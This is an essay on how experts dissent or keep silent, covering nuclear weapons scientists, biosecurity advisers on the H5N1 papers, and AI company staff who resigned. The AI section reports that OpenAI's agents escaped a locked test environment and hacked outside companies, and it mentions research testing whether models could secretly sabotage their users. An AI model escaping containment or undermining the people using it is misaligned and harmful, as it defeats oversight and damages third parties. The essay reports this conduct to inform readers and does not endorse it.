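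Batzel agreed, but he replied that the subject was "not one on which Dr. Kidder has had extensive experience" and that Kidder had no recent responsibility for designing weapons. He asked George Miller, who ran the weapons program, to write a separate report. In October 1987 the laboratory published both Kidder's *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* and Miller, Brown and Alonso's *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture, and the Role of Nuclear Testing*.

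| Question | Kidder | Miller and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are the existing weapons reliable? | Yes, with high confidence | Yes, because testing has continued |
| What do past faults show? | The 14 designs that officials often cite have little if any relevance to the 1987 stockpile | A third of designs since 1958 needed tests after deployment to resolve problems |
| Could the US rebuild old designs without tests? | Yes, they are robust enough | For a few years, while people with test experience remain |
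| What should the government do? | Fund preparations for a test ban | Study and test more before accepting new limits |

Some critics of testing said the old faults came from weapons the laboratories had not thoroughly tested. Miller and colleagues replied that there was no such thing as a thoroughly tested weapon. They pointed to two fairly recent warheads, the W68 and W84, whose explosions were weaker than experienced designers had predicted, for reasons the designers still could not explain. These cases are good evidence that tests reveal surprises, but weaker evidence that a ban would leave the US without a working deterrent, since a warhead that falls somewhat short of its predicted power may still destroy its target.

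The US stopped explosive testing in September 1992, so both sides' predictions could be partly checked against what followed. Miller and colleagues had warned that expertise might waste away in as little as three to five years. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) found that the record since 1992 showed that the stockpile could be kept safe, secure and reliable without test explosions, so Kidder was right on the main question.

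Kidder's method may not have been enough, though. The government had spent heavily on computers and experimental facilities, the kind of supplement to testing that Miller and colleagues had recommended. In 1997 Kidder still thought rebuilding proven designs would be better, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reports by Ray Kidder*.

Kidder kept publishing, and two more of his reports, both on weapon safety, have Livermore report numbers from 1991. Congress's request had given him documents to review and an official reason to disagree with his managers. Batzel could belittle Kidder's qualifications but would have found it awkward to refuse the request.

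DeWitt's case is harder to classify. In the obituary *Hugh Edgar DeWitt*, Gould and four colleagues (2014) write that he "paid a heavy price at Livermore" for his public work, but they don't say what it was. Yet he worked there for over 39 years and retired in 1996. A count of dismissals or revoked clearances would record DeWitt as unpunished, but a manager can withhold raises or interesting assignments for decades without dismissing an employee.

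### Woodruff's unsent letters

Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons program before Miller, did not oppose nuclear weapons. Miller and colleagues cite his 1985 testimony to Congress to support their claim about how quickly expertise decays without tests. Woodruff objected to what the physicist Edward Teller was telling the government about one of the laboratory's projects.

The project was the X-ray laser, a nuclear bomb that would explode in space and direct intense beams of X-rays at Soviet missiles. It was important to the case for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defense program that President Reagan announced in 1983. That December, Teller wrote to Reagan's science adviser that the laser was entering its engineering phase. Woodruff, who was responsible for the work, thought this was far too optimistic and drafted a correction, but Batzel would not let him send it. A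 year later, Teller suggested to Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser, that one laser the size of a desk might destroy the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Woodruff drafted another letter, and Batzel blocked that too.

The evidence for the laser was poor. Gould and his co-authors write that the sensors used to confirm the laser effect were known to be faulty by April 1984, and that a test that August confirmed the fault. Wildly optimistic claims continued as late as 1987. DeWitt helped make sure government officials heard about the problem.

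Woodruff resigned as head of the weapons program in October 1985. He stayed at Livermore in a much lower position, with a windowless office nicknamed "Gorky West", after Sakharov's place of exile. Livermore belonged to the University of California, which had founded it in 1952 as an addition to its radiation laboratory (Hardman, *UC Berkeley*, 2016), so Woodruff could take a grievance to the university. He won it in 1987, and the laboratory put him in charge of work on verifying arms treaties.

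The dispute became public that October, when a group of scientists released some of his papers. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, reported on it in 1988. Its investigators found that Teller's statements were at the optimistic end of opinion within the laboratory and confirmed that Woodruff's letters had not been sent, but they also accepted much of the laboratory's account.

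Woodruff had followed the chain of command, and for almost four years the public debate on missile defense lacked the views of the manager who knew most about the X-ray laser. When Bethe and Garwin joined the campaign against Reagan's program, they could argue from general physics, as they had in 1968, that an attacker would find ways around it. Woodruff could hardly have done the same, because his objection depended on the secret results of particular underground tests.

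### Postol and the television pictures

Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist who had advised the US Navy and still held a clearance, found a way to check a military claim without secret data. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia during the 1991 Gulf War, and the US Army tried to stop them with Patriot interceptors. President George H. W. Bush announced in February that Patriots had stopped 41 of 42 Scuds. The Army later claimed success rates of about 80% in Saudi Arabia and 50% in Israel, then lowered them to 70% and 40%.

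Postol and his colleague George Lewis studied news videos of the attacks. American television cameras record about 30 frames a second, so if a Scud and a Patriot approach each other at 3 kilometers per second, the distance between them shrinks by about 100 meters from one frame to the next. A hit and a near miss therefore look the same on video, but a viewer can see a miss of several hundred meters or a Scud warhead that carries on and explodes on the ground. Postol and Lewis found many such failures and no clear example of a Patriot destroying a warhead.

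Defenders of the Patriot, including its manufacturer, Raytheon, objected that the cameras were too slow and that the videos covered only some of the engagements. Camera speed may have mattered in close encounters, but it doesn't explain the explosions on the ground. Because the coverage was incomplete, the videos can't give an exact success rate. The General Accounting Office, which had access to the Army's own data, concluded in September 1992 that there was strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. A panel of physicists later reviewed the video method and found it sound.

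Early in 1992, after Postol published his first analysis in the journal *International Security*, the Defense Investigative Service told him that the article contained classified information and that discussing it would violate secrecy rules. He replied that he had used public sources, and he kept discussing it. He testified that April before a House subcommittee investigating the Patriot, and the government did not prosecute him.

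Postol's clearance gave officials a way to threaten him, even though the evidence for his argument didn't come from it. A journalist without a clearance could have discussed the same article with much less to fear. For this reason, some academics who study weapons prefer not to hold a clearance, although they then can't learn what the secret data would add.

### What the safer methods left out

Bethe, Garwin and Postol had employers outside the weapons program and could argue from public information. The three Livermore physicists depended on the laboratory for their salaries. Among them, Kidder had the clearest invitation from Congress and seems to have had the least trouble. Outside employment, public information and an invitation from Congress may protect dissenters, but six cases are too few to be sure.

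The safest arguments were also narrow. Scientists who testified against missile defense in 1969 thought that the system would not work and that building it could start a new arms race. Primack and von Hippel report that the debate increasingly focused on whether it would work, because opponents hoped technical arguments would persuade members of Congress across the political spectrum. That was probably good tactics, but a better radar could resolve a technical objection without reducing the danger of an arms race.

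A sponsor in Congress narrows the subject in a different way, by choosing the question. The six members who wrote to Batzel asked about reliability, so Kidder wrote about reliability. Batzel pointed out in his reply that reliability was only one of many reasons for testing, and Miller and colleagues listed others, including the development of new weapons. Kidder had not been invited to answer the larger question of whether the US needed those weapons.

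Some dissent stayed within the committee because nobody asked about it. In 1972 Nixon's science advisers considered whether the US should end compulsory smallpox vaccination. Garwin was the only one of the 18 members to object, arguing that an unvaccinated population would be an enormous target for terrorists. The others may well have been right, since the vaccine occasionally killed people and the disease was disappearing. But people deciding whether to vaccinate their children did not hear that a presidential adviser saw this danger. Garwin says he set out the argument in a paper he gave in Pisa in 2001.

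## Biosecurity advisers, defectors and grant holders

Garwin needed nobody's permission to discuss a smallpox attack in Pisa. Most research on dangerous pathogens is open, and US law doesn't automatically classify facts about a virus when they are discovered, as it does facts about warheads. A typical virologist has no security clearance to lose. The US government controls the work mainly by funding it, largely through the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and by deciding who may keep the most dangerous organisms, which it calls select agents. Laboratories must register to hold these, and their staff must pass background checks.

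Scientists can run into these controls without saying anything controversial. In 2017 Seema Lakdawala, then a virologist at the University of Pittsburgh, received a shipment of weakened bird flu viruses. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that university safety officers thought the viruses were select agents and brought the police to confiscate them, and that the FBI called her soon afterward. She hired a lawyer, and by her account the university eventually accepted that the viruses weren't dangerous. The university told Undark it had followed all appropriate protocols.

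Biologists also have a safety reason to stay silent, separate from any concern about their careers. A published method for making a virus more contagious could help someone start a pandemic, and using it would require far less industrial capacity than building a hydrogen bomb. Many experts therefore think some details should stay unpublished.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin each submitted a paper on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed around half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Both scientists had altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers usually use to model human infection. NIH had funded both projects.

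The government sent the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an NIH-run panel of outside experts. The board advised the journals to publish the general finding but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. David Relman, a microbiologist on the board, recalled in The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* that this first decision was unanimous.

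Two other board members, Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), write in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that the World Health Organization held a meeting where the attendees, almost all influenza researchers, favored full publication. Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers, and the board met again behind closed doors on March 29 and 30, 2012. Officials told the members that removing details would bring the papers under export controls, and that sharing the details only with selected people wasn't feasible. The board could no longer choose the compromise it had recommended and had to vote for or against publication.

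NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision. The majority concluded that Fouchier's altered virus did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority concluded that it probably was both, and that the paper would directly help someone misuse the work. All 18 members had the same manuscripts and classified briefing, so they disagreed even on the technical question despite having access to the same evidence.

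### Osterholm's letter

Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, was one of the six. That April he wrote to Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board, that her agency had designed the meeting "to produce the outcome that occurred". Someone leaked the letter to *Science*. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), published by Osterholm's own center, summarizes his complaints. He objected that the experts who advised on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research and so would be affected by the board's decision. He also objected that nobody who tracked H5N1 in the field spoke about whether the details would help. He called the classified briefing one of the most useless he had ever heard, though he said he did not suspect a sinister motive.

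Patterson replied that NIH had wanted a rigorous discussion, not a particular result. She wrote that Osterholm had received the draft agenda on March 21 and had not commented, and that NIH had no record of him suggesting other experts. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she added that many members had found the briefing thorough and that the board members were themselves the impartial experts.

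Her answer about the agenda is fair, but her answer about conflicts of interest is weaker. A board whose members come from many fields still needs technical advice from someone with nothing at stake. Undark reports that NIH director Francis Collins and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the research, both argued for publication at the meeting. They may have been right, but they were also defending their own agency's decision to fund the work.

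Osterholm directed one of five influenza research centers NIH supported, so he was criticizing a funder he depended on. The excerpts in *Osterholm's Letter to the National Institute of Health* (2012) include a comment from an unnamed influenza virologist who thought some outspoken colleagues were understating the risk of full publication. Osterholm wrote that he had talked with many influenza researchers who agreed, which suggests the field was more divided than it looked, although readers have only his word for how many there were.

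### How the board lost its original members

NIH changed the board's charter the same month. Pandora Report's *Is the NSABB Still Relevant to Today’s Biosecurity Challenges?* (2014) notes that the new version dropped the board's power to review specific experiments. The board met once more, in November 2012, and then did not meet for over a year and a half. NIH said it had not needed the board. Osterholm told Reuters that NIH had scheduled three telephone meetings on how to weigh the risks and benefits of such experiments, and canceled each at the last minute without giving a reason.

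On Sunday, July 13, 2014, 11 of the board's 23 voting members learned by email that NIH had approved their replacements. In the message, which Begley and Morgan quote, the board's executive director wrote, "This may come as welcome news!" Two days earlier, health officials had released details of how a government laboratory had mishandled anthrax.

NIH called the change routine. The 11 were the last of the original members, and NIH had already extended their terms several times. In CIDRAP News' *Wholesale roster change coming for US biosecurity board*, Relman said he had "some suspicion" that members' positions had influenced the decision, but no objective evidence. Paul Keim, a former chair who also lost his seat, rejected the idea, saying NIH had simply let a backlog build up and "did not target us for our views".

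Keim is probably right that the removals were routine. NIH replaced every remaining original member, including Michael Imperiale, who had found the case for publishing the bird flu papers compelling. A purge of dissenters would have been more selective. But the charter change and the canceled meetings are harder to explain as routine, and they limited what the board could say far more than the change of members did.

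The day after the email, four of the departing members, Osterholm, Relman, Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, signed a public statement calling for limits on experiments like Fouchier's. They had been critical while they still had their seats, and Osterholm said in CIDRAP News' *Experts call for risk-benefit talks on lab-modified pathogens* that the group had been planning its meeting for weeks and that several members had discussed the issue informally since 2012. The statement's timing is therefore weak evidence that losing their seats freed them to speak.

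### Rival statements about dangerous experiments

In a statement with 18 original signers, the Cambridge Working Group (2014) asked scientists to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until there had been a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied two weeks later that researchers could do such work safely and that its benefits were hard to predict. That reply had 36 original signers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, according to CIDRAP News' *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*. Hundreds of scientists eventually signed each statement, and some signed both.

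Edelmann (2017) studied what predicted which statement a scientist signed. Scientists tended to take the same side as their coauthors, especially if they opposed the experiments. Specialists in fields close to the work, such as virology and immunology, were more likely to support it. The study didn't model grants, so it can't show whether funding predicted the side taken. Virologists may have supported the experiments because they needed the money, knew the safety precautions better, or had friends who supported them.

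NIH funding alone doesn't seem to have kept critics quiet. Osterholm had it, as did Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University biologist who signed the Cambridge statement and became one of the harshest critics of NIH. Ebright was still leading two NIH-funded projects when he testified to the Senate in 2024, and he described them as research on bacteria and new antibiotics (Ebright, 2024). A ban on making flu viruses more contagious would not have affected that work, but it would have ended a large part of Fouchier's research. Dependence on a particular line of work may therefore influence what experts say more than dependence on the agency that funds it. A researcher could test this by comparing virologists who had grants for the disputed experiments with virologists who had grants of similar size for other work.

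Employment may have mattered too. Several US government scientists signed the Scientists for Science statement as private individuals, including staff of the institute that had funded the bird flu research. None of the 18 original Cambridge signers worked for the US government. This contrast is only suggestive, since the organizers had invited most of the 18 to a meeting.

The dispute also shows how far apart experts can be on a number. Later in 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who had both signed the Cambridge statement, published an estimate in the journal *mBio*. They started from past records of about 2 accidental infections for every 1,000 years of work in a high-security laboratory, and assumed a 5% to 60% chance that an infection with a highly contagious new flu would spread widely:

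0.002 × 0.05 to 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0001 to 0.0012 pandemics per laboratory per year

That is one pandemic every 800 to 10,000 years for a single laboratory. Fouchier replied in the same journal that an infection from work like his would spread to others less than once every 33 billion years.

Fouchier knew his laboratory far better than his critics did. At a 2015 workshop, he told Lipsitch: "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense." His own estimate started from a low rate of infection and reduced it further for each safeguard, such as special equipment, vaccination and quarantine. Multiplying the reductions is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, but a careless laboratory may neglect several at once. The same assumption of independence makes ten silent insiders look so reassuring. Lipsitch and Inglesby used an average over many laboratories, which may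 overstate the risk at an unusually careful one. Their figure is still more believable, because no one has enough experience of any laboratory to justify a number like 33 billion.

In October 2014, three months after the Cambridge statement, the government stopped new funding for such experiments on influenza and some coronaviruses. It lifted the pause in 2017 and set up a review committee whose members were anonymous.

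### Pasechnik and Alibek

Soviet biologists who knew about their country's germ weapons had no public debate to join. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 during a trip to France. He told British intelligence that Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories, was hiding a biological weapons program far larger than Western governments had believed. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1972 banning such weapons. Britain and the US pressed Mikhail Gorbachev to end the program, and in 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it had existed.

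Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected to the US that fall and became Ken Alibek. In his memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), he describes helping to mislead the British and American experts who toured Soviet laboratories in 1991. He confirmed much of what Pasechnik had reported and added a great deal about production and planning.

Leaving clearly made both men more accurate about the Soviet program, because their jobs had required them to help conceal it. Two senior defectors gave broadly similar accounts, and a president who had reason to deny them admitted the main point. Some of Alibek's other claims had less support. For instance, some Western scientists doubted his claim that Soviet scientists had worked on combining smallpox with other viruses.

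*Selling the threat of bioterrorism* (Willman, 2007) describes how Alibek raised fears of future attacks, helped to shape US policy and sought to profit. By then he was raising money for a drug factory in Ukraine, and his company planned to sell its products to the US emergency stockpile. He told the Los Angeles Times (2007) that an attack could kill "hundreds of millions, if not billions" of people. In an earlier essay, *Biological Weapons in the 21st Century*, he wrote as president of a biodefense company that such weapons had become a real threat "as never before".

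Alibek had been in a position to know what the Soviet Union could make, but by 2007 his knowledge of Russian laboratories was 15 years old, and he had no special knowledge of what terrorists could make. Wright (2006), in *Terrorists and biological weapons*, argues that the idea of a huge bioterrorist threat had become received wisdom in Washington by the end of the Clinton administration, despite informed dissent. People there were receptive to Alibek's warnings, which drew their authority from his past rather than from his evidence about terrorists.

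He may still have believed every word, and people who are sincerely alarmed do start companies to deal with the danger. The absence of a catastrophic attack since then doesn't refute him, because he was describing what could happen. But his business did better when people were frightened, so outsiders needed evidence for his forecasts from someone without a product to sell. Pasechnik also went into biotechnology, in Britain, but he gave few interviews, and nobody has much reason to accuse him of exaggerating. Two cases are too few to show whether publicity or business makes defectors less careful.

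### Rick Bright's removal

Rick Bright ran the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, the US agency that pays for vaccines and drugs against pandemics. The Department of Health and Human Services removed him on April 20, 2020, and gave him a narrower post at NIH. According to Michigan Public (2020), Bright said he was removed because he wanted to spend money on properly tested Covid-19 treatments and not on drugs such as hydroxychloroquine, which President Trump was promoting. Trump called him "a disgruntled employee who's trying to help the Democrats win an election".

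Bright complained to the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that handles whistleblower cases. According to his lawyers, the office found within weeks that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe his removal was retaliation (The Nation Thailand, *Office of Special Counsel says 'reasonable grounds' to believe vaccine official's ouster*, 2020). Republicans disputed his account. In a letter to the office, Representative Jim Jordan described the move as a transfer to lead a new testing program and criticized Bright for taking paid leave instead of starting the job (Jordan, 2020).

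The department settled with Bright in August 2021, after Trump had left office. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel confirms that he had disclosed concerns about the drugs and the pandemic response before he was reassigned, but the settlement doesn't prove why the department moved him. His lawyer said in The Hill's *Whistleblower scientist settles complaint over Trump COVID-19 response* that the inquiry into Bright's wider allegations of wrongdoing was continuing.

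Bright's statements held up well. In June 2020 a large British trial found that hydroxychloroquine did not help patients hospitalized with Covid-19, and US regulators withdrew their emergency authorization for it. In May he had told Congress that without better planning the country could face the "darkest winter in modern history", and by January 2021 Covid-19 was killing about 3,000 Americans a day. He had formed these views, and voiced many of them inside the government, before he lost his job, and losing it gave him a much larger audience.

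### Health scientists in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 NIH staff published the Bethesda Declaration, a letter to their director, Jay Bhattacharya, protesting political interference, layoffs and cuts. 27 UNIHTED's *The Bethesda Declaration* (2025) states that NIH had ended 2,100 research grants worth about $9.5 billion since January. Kekatos's *NIH scientists sign open letter criticizing Trump administration's grant cancellations, firings* (2025) reports 92 signers who gave their names and 250 whose identities the organizers had checked but kept secret. Nearly three in four signers therefore stayed anonymous. This share is an unusually direct measure of fear, though it leaves out anyone too frightened to sign, and the letter covered much more than pandemics.

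Bhattacharya answered that "respectful dissent in science is productive", according to Fierce Biotech's *300-plus NIH staffers demand director reverse funding and workforce cuts*. Other events that year gave staff reason to doubt this. The same month, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the government's vaccine advisory committee, citing conflicts of interest. In September Jeanne Marrazzo, whom the administration had put on leave as head of NIH's infectious disease institute, filed a whistleblower complaint alleging retaliation for objecting to research cuts and officials' hostility toward vaccines. Kennedy dismissed her a few weeks later.

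Bhattacharya and his deputy, Matthew Memoli, wrote that the established approach to pandemic preparedness had "failed catastrophically" and might have caused Covid-19. The virologist Angela Rasmussen rebutted them point by point in Inside Medicine, arguing that NIH's earlier research on coronaviruses and mRNA had let its scientists start on a vaccine in January 2020. Rasmussen works at a Canadian university, so Bhattacharya could not fire her, whereas an NIH scientist who made the same argument publicly would have been contradicting two superiors.

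By 2026 many of the people who might have dissented had gone. Ginexi (2026) told Congress that NIH had lost 1,112 workers with doctorates between 2025 and January 2026, and that most of its 25 advisory councils had fewer than half their members. These figures don't show how many people left because of something they had said, but whatever the reason, the vacancies left fewer council members who could cast a dissenting vote.

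### Withholding a method or an opinion

People may keep quiet about a pathogen to protect the public or to protect someone's position, and outsiders can sometimes tell which from what is left out. The NSABB first advised leaving the method out of the bird flu papers while still telling the public that H5N1 might be able to cause a pandemic. A scientist who doesn't reveal how to make a virus more contagious may be acting responsibly, because the method could help someone make a weapon. That reason doesn't apply to silence about whether a laboratory is unsafe, whether an experiment is worth the risk or whether an agency ignored a warning.

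In early 2020 some pathogen researchers wondered privately whether Covid-19 had come from a laboratory. Undark reports that Collins and Fauci took part in discussions that acknowledged the possibility, and that the public learned of these discussions more than a year later, through a lawsuit. The scientists may have had good reasons to think a natural origin was more likely, and many still think so. But saying that a lab accident was possible wouldn't help a terrorist, so biosecurity can't explain why they kept their doubts private.

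It also helps if people who withhold information say so and say when they will release it. When scientists reported a new strain of the botulism bacterium whose toxin resisted the existing antitoxin, the journal published the finding without the toxin's genetic sequence. According to Imperiale and Casadevall, the journal promised to withhold the sequence only until countermeasures were available. Readers knew what was missing and why, and could later ask whether the reason still applied.

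Another sign is who loses from the silence. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted the credit for complete papers, and NIH wanted to show that the research it had funded was useful, so all of them had something to lose by withholding the details. Silence about a laboratory accident usually benefits the laboratory. This is only a rough guide, because a cautious scientist may protect both the public and a career with the same decision.

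Some scientists keep quiet for their own safety. Felicia Goodrum, a virologist at the University of Arizona, told Undark that colleagues had grown reluctant to discuss the origins of Covid-19 or the regulation of their field because of harassment, including messages saying they should be dead. A law against retaliation by employers would do little for these scientists, because they were afraid of the public.

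Outsiders sometimes can't tell whether secrecy is justified. Osterholm called the 2012 security briefing useless, and Patterson replied that she wasn't allowed to discuss its contents. Only people with clearances could check whether the secrecy had protected the public or hidden a poor briefing. The board's majority and minority agreed that the country needed a secure way to share sensitive results with people who had a legitimate need for them. Such a system would also have let independent experts judge whether the secrecy was justified. According to Patterson's letter, further discussion led to the conclusion that nobody could set one up quickly, if at all.

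## AI company staff who resigned and staff who stayed

AI companies own most of their secrets, so their managers largely decide what staff may tell outsiders. On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking for more freedom to speak. They wrote that losing control of AI could lead to human extinction, and that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies. They expected little help from whistleblower laws because those laws focus on illegal activity, and governments did not yet regulate many of the risks.

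The signers wanted companies to drop nondisparagement clauses, accept open criticism and set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Their boldest request was that companies not punish staff who made confidential information public after the channel had failed. They agreed that staff should try the channel first, but wanted them to be free to go straight to the public if a company had no such channel.

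| Signers | Gave their names | Stayed anonymous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current employees | 1 | 4 |
| Former employees | 6 | 2 |

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. The other four current employees, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously. If the seven named signatories had been picked at random from the 13, there would have been about a 9% chance of including at most one of the five current employees. This suggests that people with jobs to lose were more afraid, but the group is too small to establish it.

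Jacob Hilton, one of the named signers, allows an unusually good comparison of the same person before and after release from a nondisparagement agreement. He wrote on the forum LessWrong in May 2024 that he had signed OpenAI's agreement a year earlier only to keep his vested equity. OpenAI released him that month, and he signed the letter in June. He had already left the company, so his release can't have changed what he knew about it. But the scandal over OpenAI's exit papers may have given him a new reason to speak. William Saunders, who had answered "no comment" when asked why he resigned, also signed by name and testified to a Senate subcommittee that September.

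### Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had spent three years training AI models. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to be careful. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), quotes a post in which Coxon wrote that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and "express fear privately".

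The next day he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His warning was therefore a forecast rather than a report of misconduct. His admission about Anthropic is easier to believe because it weakened his own case. It also suggests that he thought taking part in the race was irresponsible, however careful the company.

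Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares after four months there, or closer to six weeks according to critics whom paddo mentions. Either is a short time to judge a company. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, not on safety. He was well placed to see how fast the models were improving and what his colleagues believed, but less so to judge how the safety teams were doing.

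### Colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, the alignment science lead who publicly agreed with Coxon while still at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc also quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one.

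Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff usually hold the most equity, so if Marks is right, they can't all be concluding that the technology is safe because they have money at stake. But he gave no figures, and junior staff may just be less willing to tell a team leader that they are worried.

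Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution", and two members of OpenAI's safety staff posted that the companies should slow down. On September 13 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a CNN interview that he agreed with far more of Coxon's views than he disagreed with. As paddo points out, they agreed about the danger but not about the remedy. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary. The day before the interview, Amodei had published an essay saying that slowing down "does not mean halting model training".

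### The letter that employers could accept

Many AI company staff had already signed "Pacing the Frontier" that summer. The public statement, published on July 28, 2026, asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). A day later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed it (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Willison (2026) gives 1,324 signatures for early August, about a hundred times as many as the 2024 letter had.

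The signers of the 2024 letter wanted their employers to give up powers over them. The signers of the 2026 letter asked the government for tools that might be needed later, which required no immediate change from any company. OpenAI said in a statement, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that it hoped to contribute to the work. Pachocki signed the 2026 letter, as did Ilya Sutskever of the rival company Safe Superintelligence.

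A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. He later said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development."

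OpenAI employees who signed were therefore agreeing with their chief executive. In Kuran's model of public opinion, signing now helped a person's reputation, so some people may have signed without feeling strongly about it. The letter is good evidence that staff could safely discuss the general danger by mid-2026. It is weaker evidence of how many were privately worried, and it can't show whether an engineer could safely have criticized an upcoming launch.

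### What former staff added

| Former employee | Position | Main complaint | Evidence cited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic's safety team, until late August 2026 | Competition makes every company neglect safety | Published accounts of hacking by AI models; colleagues' fears |
| David Robinson | OpenAI's safety team, until fall 2026 | The company rushes from launch to launch | Failures that OpenAI had disclosed; his experience there |
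| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind, until 2026 | Google's AI contract with the Pentagon | His dealings with Google's managers |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Anthropic, October 2024 to about August 2026 | Distrust of rivals becomes a reason to race them | Published policy changes; his own change of mind |

Benton had already left Anthropic when Coxon resigned, and leaving had made it easier for him to speak. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he explained that he had planned to write about his decision at some point, but Coxon's resignation made him want to say more right away. He described many former colleagues as "terrified" and thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck.

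Benton's earlier work shows why it is hard to compare what people say before and after they leave. In October 2024 he was the lead author of an Anthropic paper, *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models*, which tested whether AI models could secretly undermine the people using them. The paper concluded that minimal precautions were enough for the models of the time but that stronger ones would probably be needed soon. By September 2026 he was writing that humanity might not survive the arrival of AI agents smarter than any person. He may have been holding back in 2024, but the models also improved enormously in between.

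Robinson had written much of what OpenAI told the public about safety. He led the drafting of its current policy on dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model launches, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He resigned after three and a half years and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's "culture is broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that he argued OpenAI's method of releasing products and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were getting bigger.

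An OpenAI safety staffer who quit wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* that OpenAI said in response it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

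The safety reports are the closest thing to a public record of Robinson's views before he left, but they are company documents about particular models, and whether the company is moving too fast is outside their scope. A reader therefore can't tell whether Robinson changed his mind or had thought this for years and finally had somewhere to say it.

Some online commenters were unimpressed, and one suggested that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. This would help readers judge a critic's sincerity, because a critic who still holds shares could lose money if the criticism works, while one who has sold them risks much less. It would not help readers judge whether OpenAI is careful enough.

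Turner's case is only partly about catastrophic risk. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July 2026, Turner describes trying to stop Google from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon. He drafted limits for government AI contracts in his own time and argued his case over lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, but Google signed anyway. Turner also addresses the objection that the people he criticizes may have been "saving their political capital". Thomson had found the same reasoning among officials who kept quiet about Vietnam.

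Turner wrote about private conversations with named managers. On technical matters, the others who resigned mostly relied on what the companies had already disclosed. Coxon, Benton and Robinson all cited the summer's hacking incidents, and none of them seems to have revealed an unpublished test result or the plan for an unreleased model. Like people who have signed the government's secrecy agreement, former AI staff can say that the technology is dangerous but can't produce the most recent evidence.

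Zarkesh describes how closely companies guard such evidence. Their best-kept secrets include which earlier model a new one was built from and the new model's perplexity loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Outsiders can use a series of these losses to estimate how fast a company is progressing. OpenAI chose to publish its own figures in November 2026, so no former employee had to take a risk to make them public.

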